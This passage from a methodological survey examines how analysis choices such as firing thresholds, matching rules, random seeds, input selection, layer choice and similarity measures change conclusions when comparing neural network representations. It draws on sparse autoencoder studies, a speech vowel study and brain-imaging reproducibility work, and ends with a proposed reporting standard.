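The direction of the search also affects the comparison. Nagaraj and colleagues looked for a Pythia partner for each Mamba feature and let several Mamba features share one. One-to-one matching would have left at least 20,480 Pythia features (62.5%) without a partner, even if the two models represented exactly the same concepts.

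### What counts as firing

The following invented example shows how much the firing rule can matter. Two features respond to dates, with some weak activity elsewhere:

| Token | Mamba feature | Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0 |
| trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| opened | 0.1 | 0 |
| on | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Monday | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| May | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| in | 0 | 0.1 |
| Paris | 0.1 | 0 |
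| . | 0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of zero, both features fire on four tokens and at least one fires on each of the ten, so J is 0.4. With a threshold of 1, both fire only on "Monday", "5" and "May", so J is 1. A threshold of 2.2 excludes "5" for Mamba but not for Pythia, which lowers J to 0.67. The effect of a fixed threshold therefore depends on each feature's scale. Setting the threshold at, say, 10% of each feature's maximum avoids this and gives a J of 1.

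Weak activations can also raise the overlap between unrelated features. If two independent features fire on fractions p and q of the tokens, their expected overlap is

J₀ = pq / (p + q − pq)

J₀ is 0.33 when both features fire on half the tokens and 0.38 when both fire on 55%, so features this active could reach the "aligned" range by chance, though sparse features could not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, and the features that recurred in nearly every one fired on 0.44% of tokens on average. At that rate J₀ is 0.002, and taking the best match among 32,768 unrelated features over 10 million tokens raises it only to about 0.003.

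Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates, so a score of 0.35 could be close to chance or far above it. The narrow range of scores is also suspicious. Both dictionaries probably contain features for particular common words, and with a shared tokenizer those should score close to 1, yet no feature exceeds 0.412. Widespread weak firing would explain this better than thousands of equally good matches. Shuffling one model's positions and repeating the search for partners would show what scores to expect by chance.

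The descriptions of the three exceptions come from the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, but J counts every activation above zero as firing. The "External Links" feature, for example, may also fire weakly on many other tokens, and these could largely determine its score.

### Matching by correlation

Two studies from 2024 had already matched dictionaries across language models, using the strength of the activations instead of a firing rule. For feature i in model A, they found the feature in model B whose activations on the same tokens correlate with it most:

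ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢᴬ, vⱼᴮ)

Here v is the list of a feature's activations over all tokens. Strong activations dominate the correlation, so the two date features above have a correlation of 0.98 without any threshold.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used the correlation only to pair features. They then used RSA and SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) to test whether the paired features' decoder directions are arranged similarly. SVCCA keeps the strongest dimensions of each set of directions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations.

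Lan and colleagues' similarity scores depended heavily on which feature pairs they kept. For two dictionaries trained on the same one-layer model, SVCCA was 0.73 with all pairs and 0.94 after they removed features that respond to full stops and padding. Removing features tied to randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73, so having fewer pairs does not explain the rise. They suggest that punctuation features pair badly because a model can store information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark. A feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food.

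Removing many-to-one matches usually made little difference, but between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m it raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35, leaving 3,152 of 32,768 features. In the main comparisons, typically about 20% of pairs survived all the filters, one of which required both features to share a keyword among their top five tokens. The high scores therefore describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues claim only that such similar subsets exist, and their evidence supports this.

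Scores also depended on the layers chosen. Middle layers generally scored highest, reaching 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Comparisons involving layer 0 did not differ significantly from random pairing.

Nagaraj and colleagues applied no such filters. Mamba's mixed feature responds partly to hyphens, and the Pythia feature matched to it responds to line breaks. Lan and colleagues' main filter would therefore have removed this pair before the comparison.

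### Two training runs of one architecture

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-160m under much more equal conditions, since the two models share a tokenizer, training corpus and activation width. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match for each Pythia feature. They also ran two controls, one with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed and one with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia.

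| Compared with the original Pythia dictionaries | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same model | Dictionary training | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a second Pythia | Dictionary training and model training | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | Both of these, and architecture | 0.74 |

The average correlation of 0.74 is 0.26 short of a perfect 1. Of that gap, 0.19 is already present when both dictionaries describe the same model, retraining the model adds 0.05, and the remaining 0.02 can be attributed to architecture. Without the controls, an analyst might attribute the whole gap to architecture. Differences between average correlations are a rough way to divide up causes, but the order of magnitude is clear.

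Wang and colleagues also subtracted each feature's best correlation with the second Pythia, the control, from its best correlation with Mamba. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. This difference is more informative than the raw correlation, which also depends on how complex a feature is. Features for single tokens often correlate almost perfectly. Features for broader themes tend to score between 0.3 and 0.8, because features in two models can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Such features will also correlate less well with the second Pythia, so the subtraction removes much of this effect.

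The controls don't perfectly match the main comparison. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each feature had twice as many possible partners in Mamba, which could slightly hide a real difference. Wang and colleagues also got higher scores when they searched from Mamba to Pythia, the direction Nagaraj and colleagues used, and they attribute this to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features.

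Token position could affect matching even when the models share a tokenizer. When Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, they found that information about a token entered the state one token later. If some features are delayed in the same way, comparing activations at the same token would make them look exclusive to one model. Neither study reports matching with a shift of one token, although the high average correlation suggests that most features match without it.

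### Differences between random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much dictionaries differ when only their random starting weights change. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired features one-to-one between the two dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

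Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a feature that can be sensibly described may not recur in another dictionary.

The proportion of shared features depends on the type and size of the dictionaries and on the matching rule. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty shared more than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared only decoder directions, found that a typical feature of their GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. A control therefore has to use the same dictionary type, dictionary size and matching rule as the main comparison.

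It also needs the same amount of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a custom dictionary has had enough training to match a public one. Lan and colleagues had the same problem with their own dictionaries, trained on 100 million tokens. Only 2% to 4% of pairs passed their filters, compared with 20% to 30% for public dictionaries trained on about 8 billion tokens.

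Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used that collection to compare Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, though the models' different widths probably limit the effect.

Two dictionaries for the same Pythia layer share 42% of their features under Paulo and Belrose's rule, so the same overlap between dictionaries for two architectures would not be evidence of an architectural difference. The rule used by Nagaraj and colleagues seems to accept very loose matches, because the 99.98% they report is far above the agreement that these stricter rules find within a single model.

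Seed variation could also explain Nagaraj and colleagues' three exceptions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, the type that Nagaraj and colleagues trained on Mamba, and found that 0.3% to 0.6% of features recurred in almost no other run. At that rate, between 37 and 74 of Mamba's 12,288 features would be missing from most new dictionaries trained on Mamba. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues examined in their TopK dictionaries often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, much like the three exceptions. Training a second dictionary on Mamba and applying the same matching rule would test this explanation. If the feature for slashes in web addresses has no good match in the second dictionary either, its absence from Pythia is not evidence about the effect of attention.

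## Measuring several choices on one scale: the vowel study

The studies discussed so far each vary one or two choices and report the effect in their own units, such as a CKA score or a count of exclusive features, so we can't tell from them whether the choice of layer matters more than, say, the choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski varied seven choices in one comparison and reported every effect in the same unit. They measured how well 27 representations of speech reproduce the arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages, and by how much trained speech models outperform simple descriptions of the sound spectrum.

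### A reference measured from recordings

Vowels differ mainly in the resonances of the vocal tract, called formants. The first formant rises as the mouth opens, and the second rises as the tongue moves forward. Plotting one against the other gives a rough triangle, with the vowels of "see", "spa" and "boot" near its corners. Anyone with a microphone and standard software can measure this arrangement without a neural network.

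The recordings came from FLEURS, a public collection of read sentences. For each vowel category in a language, Khaous and Wisniewski took the median values of the two formants, converted them to a scale that follows human hearing, and computed the distances between categories to use as the reference. They then averaged a representation's vectors over all the recorded examples of each category, and used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the reference distances. Each row is a whole vowel category, so the comparison has from five rows in Spanish to 28 in English.

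With an outside reference, an analyst can show that a conclusion is wrong. Suppose an analyst compares two speech models with each other and gets 0.6 with one set of vowels and 0.8 with another. The comparison alone gives no reason to prefer either score. But if the claim is that a model reproduces the arrangement of English vowels better than a spectral description does, the analyst can check it against the measured arrangement of the full inventory. If five hand-picked vowels give the opposite result from the full inventory, their result is wrong about English.

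The reference also has errors, and Khaous and Wisniewski's check can't detect all of them. They compared two halves of the recordings, which agreed almost perfectly (0.968 for English and at least 0.989 for the other languages). But if the software mismeasures a formant in the same way every time, both halves will contain the same error.

### From untrained networks to perfect recovery

A raw RSA score is hard to interpret because untrained networks don't score zero. Khaous and Wisniewski built nine networks with the architectures of three speech models and random weights, and their median score was 0.50. The reference compared with itself scores almost exactly 1. They used these two values as the ends of a scale, so a representation with score s has the position

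p = (s − 0.5024) / (0.99997 − 0.5024)

| Kind of representation | Number | RSA score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 | 80% |
| Spectral features | 3 | 0.854 | 71% |
| Audio compression models | 4 | 0.842 | 68% |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 1 | 0.757 | 51% |
| Untrained networks | 9 | 0.502 | 0% |
| Image model applied to pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.330 | −35% |

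The gap between trained models and spectral features is 0.0467, or 9.4% of the scale, with a 95% interval from 4.8% to 21.4%. The study measures its other effects as changes in this gap. The raw formants score surprisingly low, given that the reference uses two of the same four measurements. The two extra formants and the different processing must explain the low score.

Each measure needs its own scale because untrained networks scored 0.67 with linear CKA and 0.83 with Procrustes similarity. A raw score of 0.8 would be above the untrained score for CKA but below it for Procrustes. On their own scales, the gap was 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes.

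Even the number format affected some scores. In an untrained network, the average vectors for different vowels point in nearly the same direction, and the smallest cosine distances are around one millionth. Single precision loses most of the digits in these distances, so rounding errors determined their order, and a rank correlation uses only the order. When Khaous and Wisniewski switched to double precision, one score rose from 0.794 to 0.891, a shift of 19.5% of the scale. At the layers they report, no score moved by more than 0.0066.

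### Which vowels, and how many

Phoneticians disagree about how to list a language's vowels, including whether a long and a short vowel are one category or two, and whether a diphthong is one vowel or a sequence. To measure how much the list matters, Khaous and Wisniewski drew random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories, 500 for each size below the full set. They compared HuBERT, a speech model from Meta, with 40 numbers that summarise the spectrum.

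| Vowels in the set | Mean gap | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | None (full set) |

The number of vowels has no measurable effect on the average gap, but the choice of vowels has a large effect. Two analysts who each draw five vowels would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap they are trying to measure is 0.0545.

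The spread shrinks quickly as the sets get larger, and with 20 vowels it is well below the gap. Part of the drop occurs simply because larger sets overlap more. Two random sets of 20 out of 28 vowels share about 14 on average, while two sets of five share about one.

Random sets may include combinations that no language uses, so Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of the fifteen real languages. For five-vowel sets, this lowered the standard deviation from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the gap. Four statistics describing how a set covers the vowel space explained only a tenth of the variation in the gap, so an analyst can't predict the gap from a summary of the set.

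### Merging similar vowels

Analysts often merge vowels because they consider the finer distinctions unreliable. Khaous and Wisniewski reduced the 28 English vowel categories to 12, using a standard grouping by the words in which the vowels occur. Scores rose by 0.0768 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.1225 and the six strongest only 0.0284. One likely reason is that merging removes the closest pairs of vowels, which weak representations are most likely to misplace.

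The effect of merging vowels on a comparison depends on the baseline. HuBERT's lead over its untrained copies fell from 0.317 to 0.224, but the lead of trained models over spectral features grew by 0.041 because the spectral features gained less from merging. Reporting only the merged vowels would therefore understate what training adds and could overstate the advantage over spectral features.

The 12-category list was also unusual, falling at the 72nd percentile of random sets of the same size, while the inventories of four languages that had changed without a hand-made list fell between the 38th and 47th percentiles. This is weak evidence about hand-made lists in general because there was only one, and changing the distance measure moved that list's percentile by 18.6 points.

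### Minimum duration and two failed shortcuts

Researchers routinely discard very short vowels because a formant is hard to measure over a few vibrations of the vocal cords. They set different minimum durations and seldom report them. Khaous and Wisniewski raised the minimum from 0 to 100 milliseconds for eight of the representations. In Polish, the only language where spectral features beat the trained model, the gap shrank from −0.047 to −0.002, so an analyst would report a lead for the spectral features without the filter and practically a tie with it. About half of the filter's effect was differential, meaning that it changed the differences between systems, and the rest shifted them all together.

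How much the filter changed the mix of vowels in the sample did not predict this damage, so checking the mix can't replace rerunning the comparison. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that languages with a more distorted mix would show larger differential effects. They expected Russian to have the most distortion and the largest effect, because its unstressed vowels are short and reduced. Russian did lose the most vowels and had the most distorted mix, but its differential effect ranked only fourth. Across the fifteen languages, the correlation between distortion and differential effect was 0.118, which is indistinguishable from zero.

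The check fails because it uses only the sample. Removing many vowels shifts both systems' scores by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged, if the systems represent those vowels equally well, but removing even a few can change the gap if one system represents them much better. An analyst can't tell which case applies without computing both systems' scores.

Khaous and Wisniewski also tried summarising each vowel category by its median instead of its mean. Spectral features have more extreme values within a category than the trained models' representations do, so the researchers expected the median to help the spectral features more and narrow the gap. Instead, the spectral features' score fell by 0.0114 and the trained models' by 0.0074, which widened the gap slightly. The reference already used medians of formants, but the examples with extreme spectral values are not the ones with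 extreme formants, so taking medians on both sides did not discard the same examples.

### Best layer or equal depth

Comparing systems by their best layers favours a speech model with 25 layers over a spectral description with one (see the section on width and layer choice). Khaous and Wisniewski estimated by simulation that this adds about 0.026, or 5.2% of the scale, to a trained model's lead. That is 46% of the median lead in their paired comparisons, which was 0.0564.

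They also read every network at 5% of its depth and report that none of 32 paired comparisons survived the change of protocol. Yet they state in their appendix that no baseline competes with a trained speech model under either protocol. These statements are compatible only if "survived" refers to something other than which system leads, such as the size of the lead. The average gap, which is easier to interpret, fell by 0.0242, leaving the trained models with roughly half of their original advantage over spectral features.

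Comparing networks at equal depth may put the trained models at a disadvantage. *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) compared several speech models with the same two formants and found that similarity peaked between layers 2 and 4 for HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. In a 24-layer network, a depth of 5% is about layer 1, just before that peak. Khaous and Wisniewski match depths only to estimate the size of the bias, and don't claim that this removes it.

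Choosing the layer on separate data avoids both problems. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with the brain activity of people watching short videos. They picked each model's best layer using 1,000 videos and reported that layer's score on 102 others.

### The same test on generated images

Khaous and Wisniewski repeated the layer test on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that a program draws from known settings such as size and position. These settings are the reference, so measurement error can't affect it. They compared three trained vision models with four baselines not trained on any photographs: raw pixels, a compressed version of the pixels and two classic kinds of edge detector. The table gives the average scores of the trained models and the best baseline. "Held out" is a leave-one-out version of the layer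 choice.

| | Best layer | Equal depth | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 | 0.530 |
| Pairs contested by a baseline, of 12 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

ResNet-50 beats raw pixels with the best layers, but raw pixels beat all three trained models at equal depth and with held-out selection. So the problem with best layers is not limited to speech or to errors in measuring formants. The count of contested pairs needs some caution, because raw pixels already had a higher average than DINOv2 and CLIP under the best-layer rule, when only one pair counted as contested.

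### The choices side by side

The next table shows how much the gap between trained speech models and spectral features shifts, as a percentage of the scale. The gap itself is 9.4%.

| Choice | Settings compared | Shift | 95% interval | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which 14 vowels | 25th and 75th percentile of random sets | +10.7 | 9.5 to 12.1 | 1 |
| Minimum duration | 0 and 100 milliseconds | +8.6 | −4.1 to 21.1 | 15 |
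| Merging | 28 and 12 vowels | +8.3 | −7.9 to 16.6 | 1 |
| Distance for the reference | Euclidean and cosine | +7.2 | −5.4 to 16.5 | 15 |
| Layer | Best layer and 5% depth | −4.9 | −12.0 to −0.8 | 15 |
| Dimensions kept for Procrustes | 2 and 10 | −4.2 | −18.5 to 8.5 | 11 |
| Summary of each vowel | Mean and median | +0.8 | −2.5 to 4.0 | 15 |

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of vowels clearly matters most, that the next five choices have comparable effects, and that the choice between mean and median is negligible. The evidence for ranking the choice of vowels first is weaker than its narrow interval suggests, because that interval covers only random draws within English, while most of the others also cover differences between languages. The intervals for duration, merging and distance all extend well past 10.7%, so any of these three choices could matter as much as the choice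 of vowels.

The small effect in the last row is the effect of replacing a mean with a median, not of choosing whether to pool at all. The survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) describes experiments in which a classifier trained on activations from individual moments of speech led to different conclusions from one trained on activations pooled over the whole utterance.

### Which rankings survive

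In many papers, researchers only need to know which model is better. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore ranked the models under both settings of a given choice and correlated the two rankings. The ranking changed little when they changed the minimum duration (correlation of 0.922, for eight representations) or the distance (0.929, for all 27). It was also similar between random sets of 14 vowels (0.926).

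Some of this stability comes from including untrained networks in the list of 27, since they nearly always rank near the bottom and so raise the correlation. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations alone, the correlation between sets of 14 vowels was 0.838.

With five vowels, the model ranking depends heavily on which vowels are used. The correlation between the rankings from two random sets was 0.539 for all 27 representations and 0.313 for the 16, and for a quarter of the pairs of sets it was below 0.06. Five vowels give ten distances, and each vowel is part of four of them, so replacing one vowel changes 40% of the distances, compared with 7% for 28 vowels.

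Small sets also limit the scores RSA can produce. With m distances, and no ties among them, Spearman's correlation moves in steps of

12 / (m(m² − 1))

For five vowels this is 0.012, which is more than a fifth of the gap. Four models had exactly the same score. Comparisons in real languages can have the same problem, since in this study Spanish has five vowels, Mandarin seven and Polish eight.

Rankings of languages are much less stable. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the fifteen languages by the gap between a trained model and spectral features. The correlation between the rankings before and after a change was 0.507 when they changed the minimum duration and 0.518 when they changed the distance measure. When they ranked languages by typical score instead, the correlations for the same two changes were 0.786 and 0.432. A paper's claim that a multilingual model represents one language better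 than another could therefore depend on a duration filter that the paper doesn't mention.

### Why earlier studies put the measure first

Earlier work had found that the choice of measure could determine the result. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted the weakest directions of variation from the last layer of BERT, a language model, until the measured difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. With CKA as the measure, they had to delete 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

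A measure based on canonical correlation analysis, the technique behind SVCCA, detected the change at about 55%. But it made the opposite error with random seeds, rating layer 7 of one BERT as more similar to every other layer in the same network than to layer 7 of another BERT. An analyst asking whether two training runs learn the same thing could therefore get either answer, depending on the measure.

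*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on six tasks with known answers, such as telling networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels. Over all tasks, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Two versions of Procrustes also disagreed, although they differ only in whether they first scale each set of activations to the same overall size. On one graph network, similarity under the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with similarity in the networks' outputs, compared with −0.18 for the unscaled version.

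These results don't contradict the vowel study, because the studies varied different things. Ding and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and changed the measure, so they could not measure the effect of changing the inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the inputs but compared only three closely related measures, none based on canonical correlations or nearest neighbours. According to *Mind over metrics*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean. The vowel study's measures ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. On English alone, without the controls, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.635, lower than the 0.838 between two random sets of 14 vowels.

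Options within a measure also matter. Changing the reference's distance from Euclidean to cosine multiplied the gap by 1.77, though both versions are RSA. The vowel study is good evidence that inputs can matter as much as the choice among these three measures, but it can't show that they matter more than the choice among all measures. In the comparison of vision and language models described earlier, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap were applied to the same images and captions, but the trend with capability largely disappeared for CKA and persisted for nearest-neighbour overlap.

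### How far the sizes carry over

The results for the choice of vowels and for merging come only from English, the only language in the sample with 28 categories. They also apply only when a row combines many inputs, as in much of neuroscience. When each row is a single image or sentence, the analyst has no grouping to choose but still has to decide which inputs to include.

The choice of inputs seems to matter for vision models too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used CKA to compare every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image collections. A pair's similarity often changed between collections, but the order of the pairs was mostly stable, with an average correlation of 0.756 between collections. Collections of aircraft and medical images agreed least with the rest. Models trained without labels or captions had the most stable similarities,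 and the least stable were between a model trained on captioned images and a supervised model. As in the vowel study, rankings were more stable than values, but without an outside reference we can't tell which collection gave the right answer.

Of the vowel study's ten predictions recorded in advance, five failed, four were only partly right and one went untested, so even researchers studying these choices could not reliably predict their effects. They also did not test at least two choices, the units of the reference and the normalisation of the activations. Normalisation was the choice that reversed the comparison between trained and untrained networks in visual cortex.

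## What a comparison should report

Researchers can't reliably predict which choices will change a result, so a paper has to state its choices and test some of them. Brain imaging researchers faced this problem earlier. They have counted how often papers omit choices and measured how much results differ when different teams analyse the same data.

### The precedent in brain imaging

An fMRI analysis turns raw scans into a map of which parts of the brain respond to a task. The analyst corrects for head movement, smooths the images, fits a statistical model and decides how strong a response must be to count. In 2012 the psychologist Joshua Carp published a survey of 241 fMRI studies, drawn at random from 1,392 open-access papers. Jarrett (2012), in *Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail*, reports that Carp looked at 179 methodological decisions. More than a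 third of the studies did not fully describe the number, length and spacing of their trials. Only 21.6% gave their criteria for discarding data because of head movement. Of the 59% that said they had formally corrected for multiple comparisons, nearly a third did not name the method.

The studies also differed in their methods. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, counts 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps, almost one per study, and considers this an underestimate because so many papers didn't report every step. To find out how much the steps matter, Carp took one dataset of 13 people performing a simple task and analysed it in all 6,912 combinations of ten steps with two to four options each. Many of the analyses agreed on the broad regions involved, but the strongest response in the left hemisphere fell in 672 different places. A researcher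 could try several analyses and publish the most favourable one, although Jarrett notes that there was no evidence of brain imagers doing so.

In a larger experiment in 2020, seventy teams analyzed the same dataset, which contained scans of 108 people making risky decisions (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a given brain region responded. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, every team used a different analysis. The commentary *The Failure of Blobology* quotes proportions of teams answering yes that range from 5.7% for one question to 84.3% for another. For the first question, 37.1% of teams answered yes, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed 47% of the time.

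The yes-or-no format made the disagreement look worse than it was. *Go Figure*, which argues for showing more of the data in brain images, points out that the teams' maps were much more alike before thresholding. A large group of teams had strongly correlated maps, and the threshold turned small differences between them into opposite answers. Lists of exclusive features have the same weakness. If the cut-off for the relative decoder norm is 0.2, a feature that scores 0.19 in one run and 0.21 in the next drops off the list. A paper that lists exclusive features should therefore also publish the score of every feature in the dictionary.

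Russell Poldrack and colleagues proposed reporting guidelines for brain imaging in 2008. Most of the 241 studies in Carp's survey appeared later, but none followed the guidelines fully. In 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published a more detailed set, known as COBIDAS. *Can We Standardize Clinical Functional Neuroimaging Procedures?* lists the seven areas it covers, including preprocessing, statistical modelling and data sharing. *Future Directions for Chemosensory Connectomes* describes COBIDAS's shared vocabulary, minimum standards and checklist, which authors complete while writing their methods section.

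Some of the COBIDAS rules would apply to neural networks almost unchanged. Authors who split brain activity into components must explain how they chose the number of components, and those who learn a dictionary of features should similarly explain how they chose its size. Authors who search several brain networks for an effect must correct for the search, and the same problem arises when reporting the best-matching pair of layers.

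The 2008 guidelines had little visible effect, so publishing a checklist is probably not enough. Journals that publish clinical trials required authors to follow reporting guidelines, which seems to have improved reporting modestly.

### Multiverse analysis

From a complete report, readers can learn which analysis a team ran, but not what another analysis would have found. In 2016 the psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed that a single team run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results, which they called a multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the choices and the reasonable options for each, forms all the combinations, and removes any that are mathematically the same as another. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, did this for the comparison of networks with visual cortex described earlier. Removing duplicates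 from the 36 combinations left 28 distinct analyses.

Carp's study of 6,912 analyses includes a simple way to measure how much each choice contributes. For a choice c, take two options a and b, hold all the other choices at some setting r, and compare the results s:

effect of c = average of |s(a, r) − s(b, r)|

The average runs over all pairs of options and all settings of the other choices. In a comparison of networks, s should be the gap between two systems, so that effects common to both cancel out. The average is never exactly zero, because absolute differences turn random variation into a positive number. Including the random seed as one of the choices provides a baseline, since a choice that changes the result no more than a new seed does is probably unimportant.

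### Recommendations for network comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated Carp's survey for comparisons between networks. Khaous and Wisniewski say that researchers almost never report their choice of inputs, but the only counts they cite come from brain imaging. Several authors have nevertheless recommended what a paper should report.

Leutenegger gives seven numbered recommendations for comparing networks with brains:

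1. Normalise each voxel within its scanning session or over the images used, and report how much the ranking depends on this and on centring the network's units.
2. Repeat the ranking on a second dataset, acquired and normalised differently.
3. Report the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score that noise in the data allows.
4. Test simple baselines, such as maps of brightness and contrast.
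5. Avoid showing all participants the images in the same order, or include the order in the model.
6. For claims about rankings, run a small multiverse of distances and normalisations, and report separately how far the networks match the brain in the length and in the direction of their activation patterns.
7. State how the normalisation statistics of an untrained network were set.

The advice about order comes from a problem in the THINGS data. Two of the three participants saw the images in the same order, which could explain part of any agreement between those two.

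The checklist by Khaous and Wisniewski has nine items. The first three, which follow from their results, are to list every category compared, to report the rule for selecting inputs and vary it, and to compare networks at matched depth or say that this was not done. Most of the others come from mistakes they found in their own work. They had not stored which vowel recording each activation came from, so they could not look up the recording's duration later. As a result, they could test the minimum duration on only eight of their 27 representations, and testing the rest would have taken about three days on a graphics processor. They also had two versions of six of their eleven downloaded models and no record of which version they had used. One of their automatic checks passed because it contained no tests.

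One paper's most damaging mistake was pooling the two sides of the comparison differently, which made an effect in one language look four times its true size. For six weeks, that effect was the main motivation for the paper. The researchers had been following a checklist all along, but they added each of these items only after running into the problem.

For scores that may be inflated by chance, Gröger and colleagues recommend reporting a calibrated score together with a p-value, because the calibrated score depends on the significance level the analyst picks. If b of K shuffled runs score at least as high as the real pairing, then

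p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, a p-value can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. That is low enough for testing one pair of models but may not be for testing many. One study used 200 shuffles to test 204 pairs. Under the strict Holm correction, its smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.05/204, which takes at least 4,079 shuffles. The study used the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which accepts a p-value of 0.005 if at least 21 of the 204 pairs reach it. A paper should therefore report the number of shuffles and the correction along with the score.

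Other work standardises the measures themselves. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the definitions and invariances of many measures in one notation, and the ReSi benchmark runs 24 of them on the same tests. This helps when two groups mean different things by RSA or compute CKA differently, but not when they apply the same formula to different inputs or to differently matched tokens.

### A proposed standard

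This proposal, which is not a published guideline, draws on the recommendations above and the problems found in the earlier cases. It has four parts: a record of the choices, a minimum set of reruns, three controls and a line of results.

The record has one line for each choice, giving the value used, the alternatives tried and the reason. "Default setting of the software" is an acceptable reason, and more useful than giving no reason. The next table is a completed record for the dictionary that Thasarathan and colleagues trained on three vision models.

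| Choice | Value used | Alternatives reported | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | DINOv2, SigLIP, supervised ViT; exact versions: NOT STATED | None | Different kinds of training |
| Images | ImageNet; image size: NOT STATED | Photographs of textures and faces, for testing only | To test the dictionary on new kinds of image |
| Class token | Removed from DINOv2 and the ViT | None | SigLIP has none |
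| Token grid | DINOv2 interpolated to match 16-pixel patches; method: NOT STATED | None | To match the other two models |
| Layer | Last | None | Earlier work found that it gives better features |
| Scaling of activations | Mean and standard deviation from 1,000 samples; per unit or overall: NOT STATED | None | Models differ in scale |
| Scaling inside the encoder | Batch normalisation | None | NOT STATED |
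| Dictionary size | 6,144 features | None | Eight times the largest model width |
| Active features per patch | NOT STATED | None | NOT STATED |
| Training loss | Absolute error in the appendix, a squared-error norm in the main text | Squared error | Better training and clearer features |
| Firing threshold | NOT STATED | None | NOT STATED |
| Random seeds | NOT STATED | None | NOT STATED |

Of these gaps, the firing threshold matters more than the exact model versions, which matter mainly to someone repeating the study. The threshold can determine which model appears to share a feature least, as the worked example with small objects showed. The batch normalisation is easy to miss because the encoder formula omits it. It rescales each feature's values separately for each model, which could make a feature fire at more similar rates in all three. Thasarathan and colleagues also mention that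 training became sensitive to its settings as they added models and that they searched for the best configuration, so they must have run alternatives whose results they did not publish.

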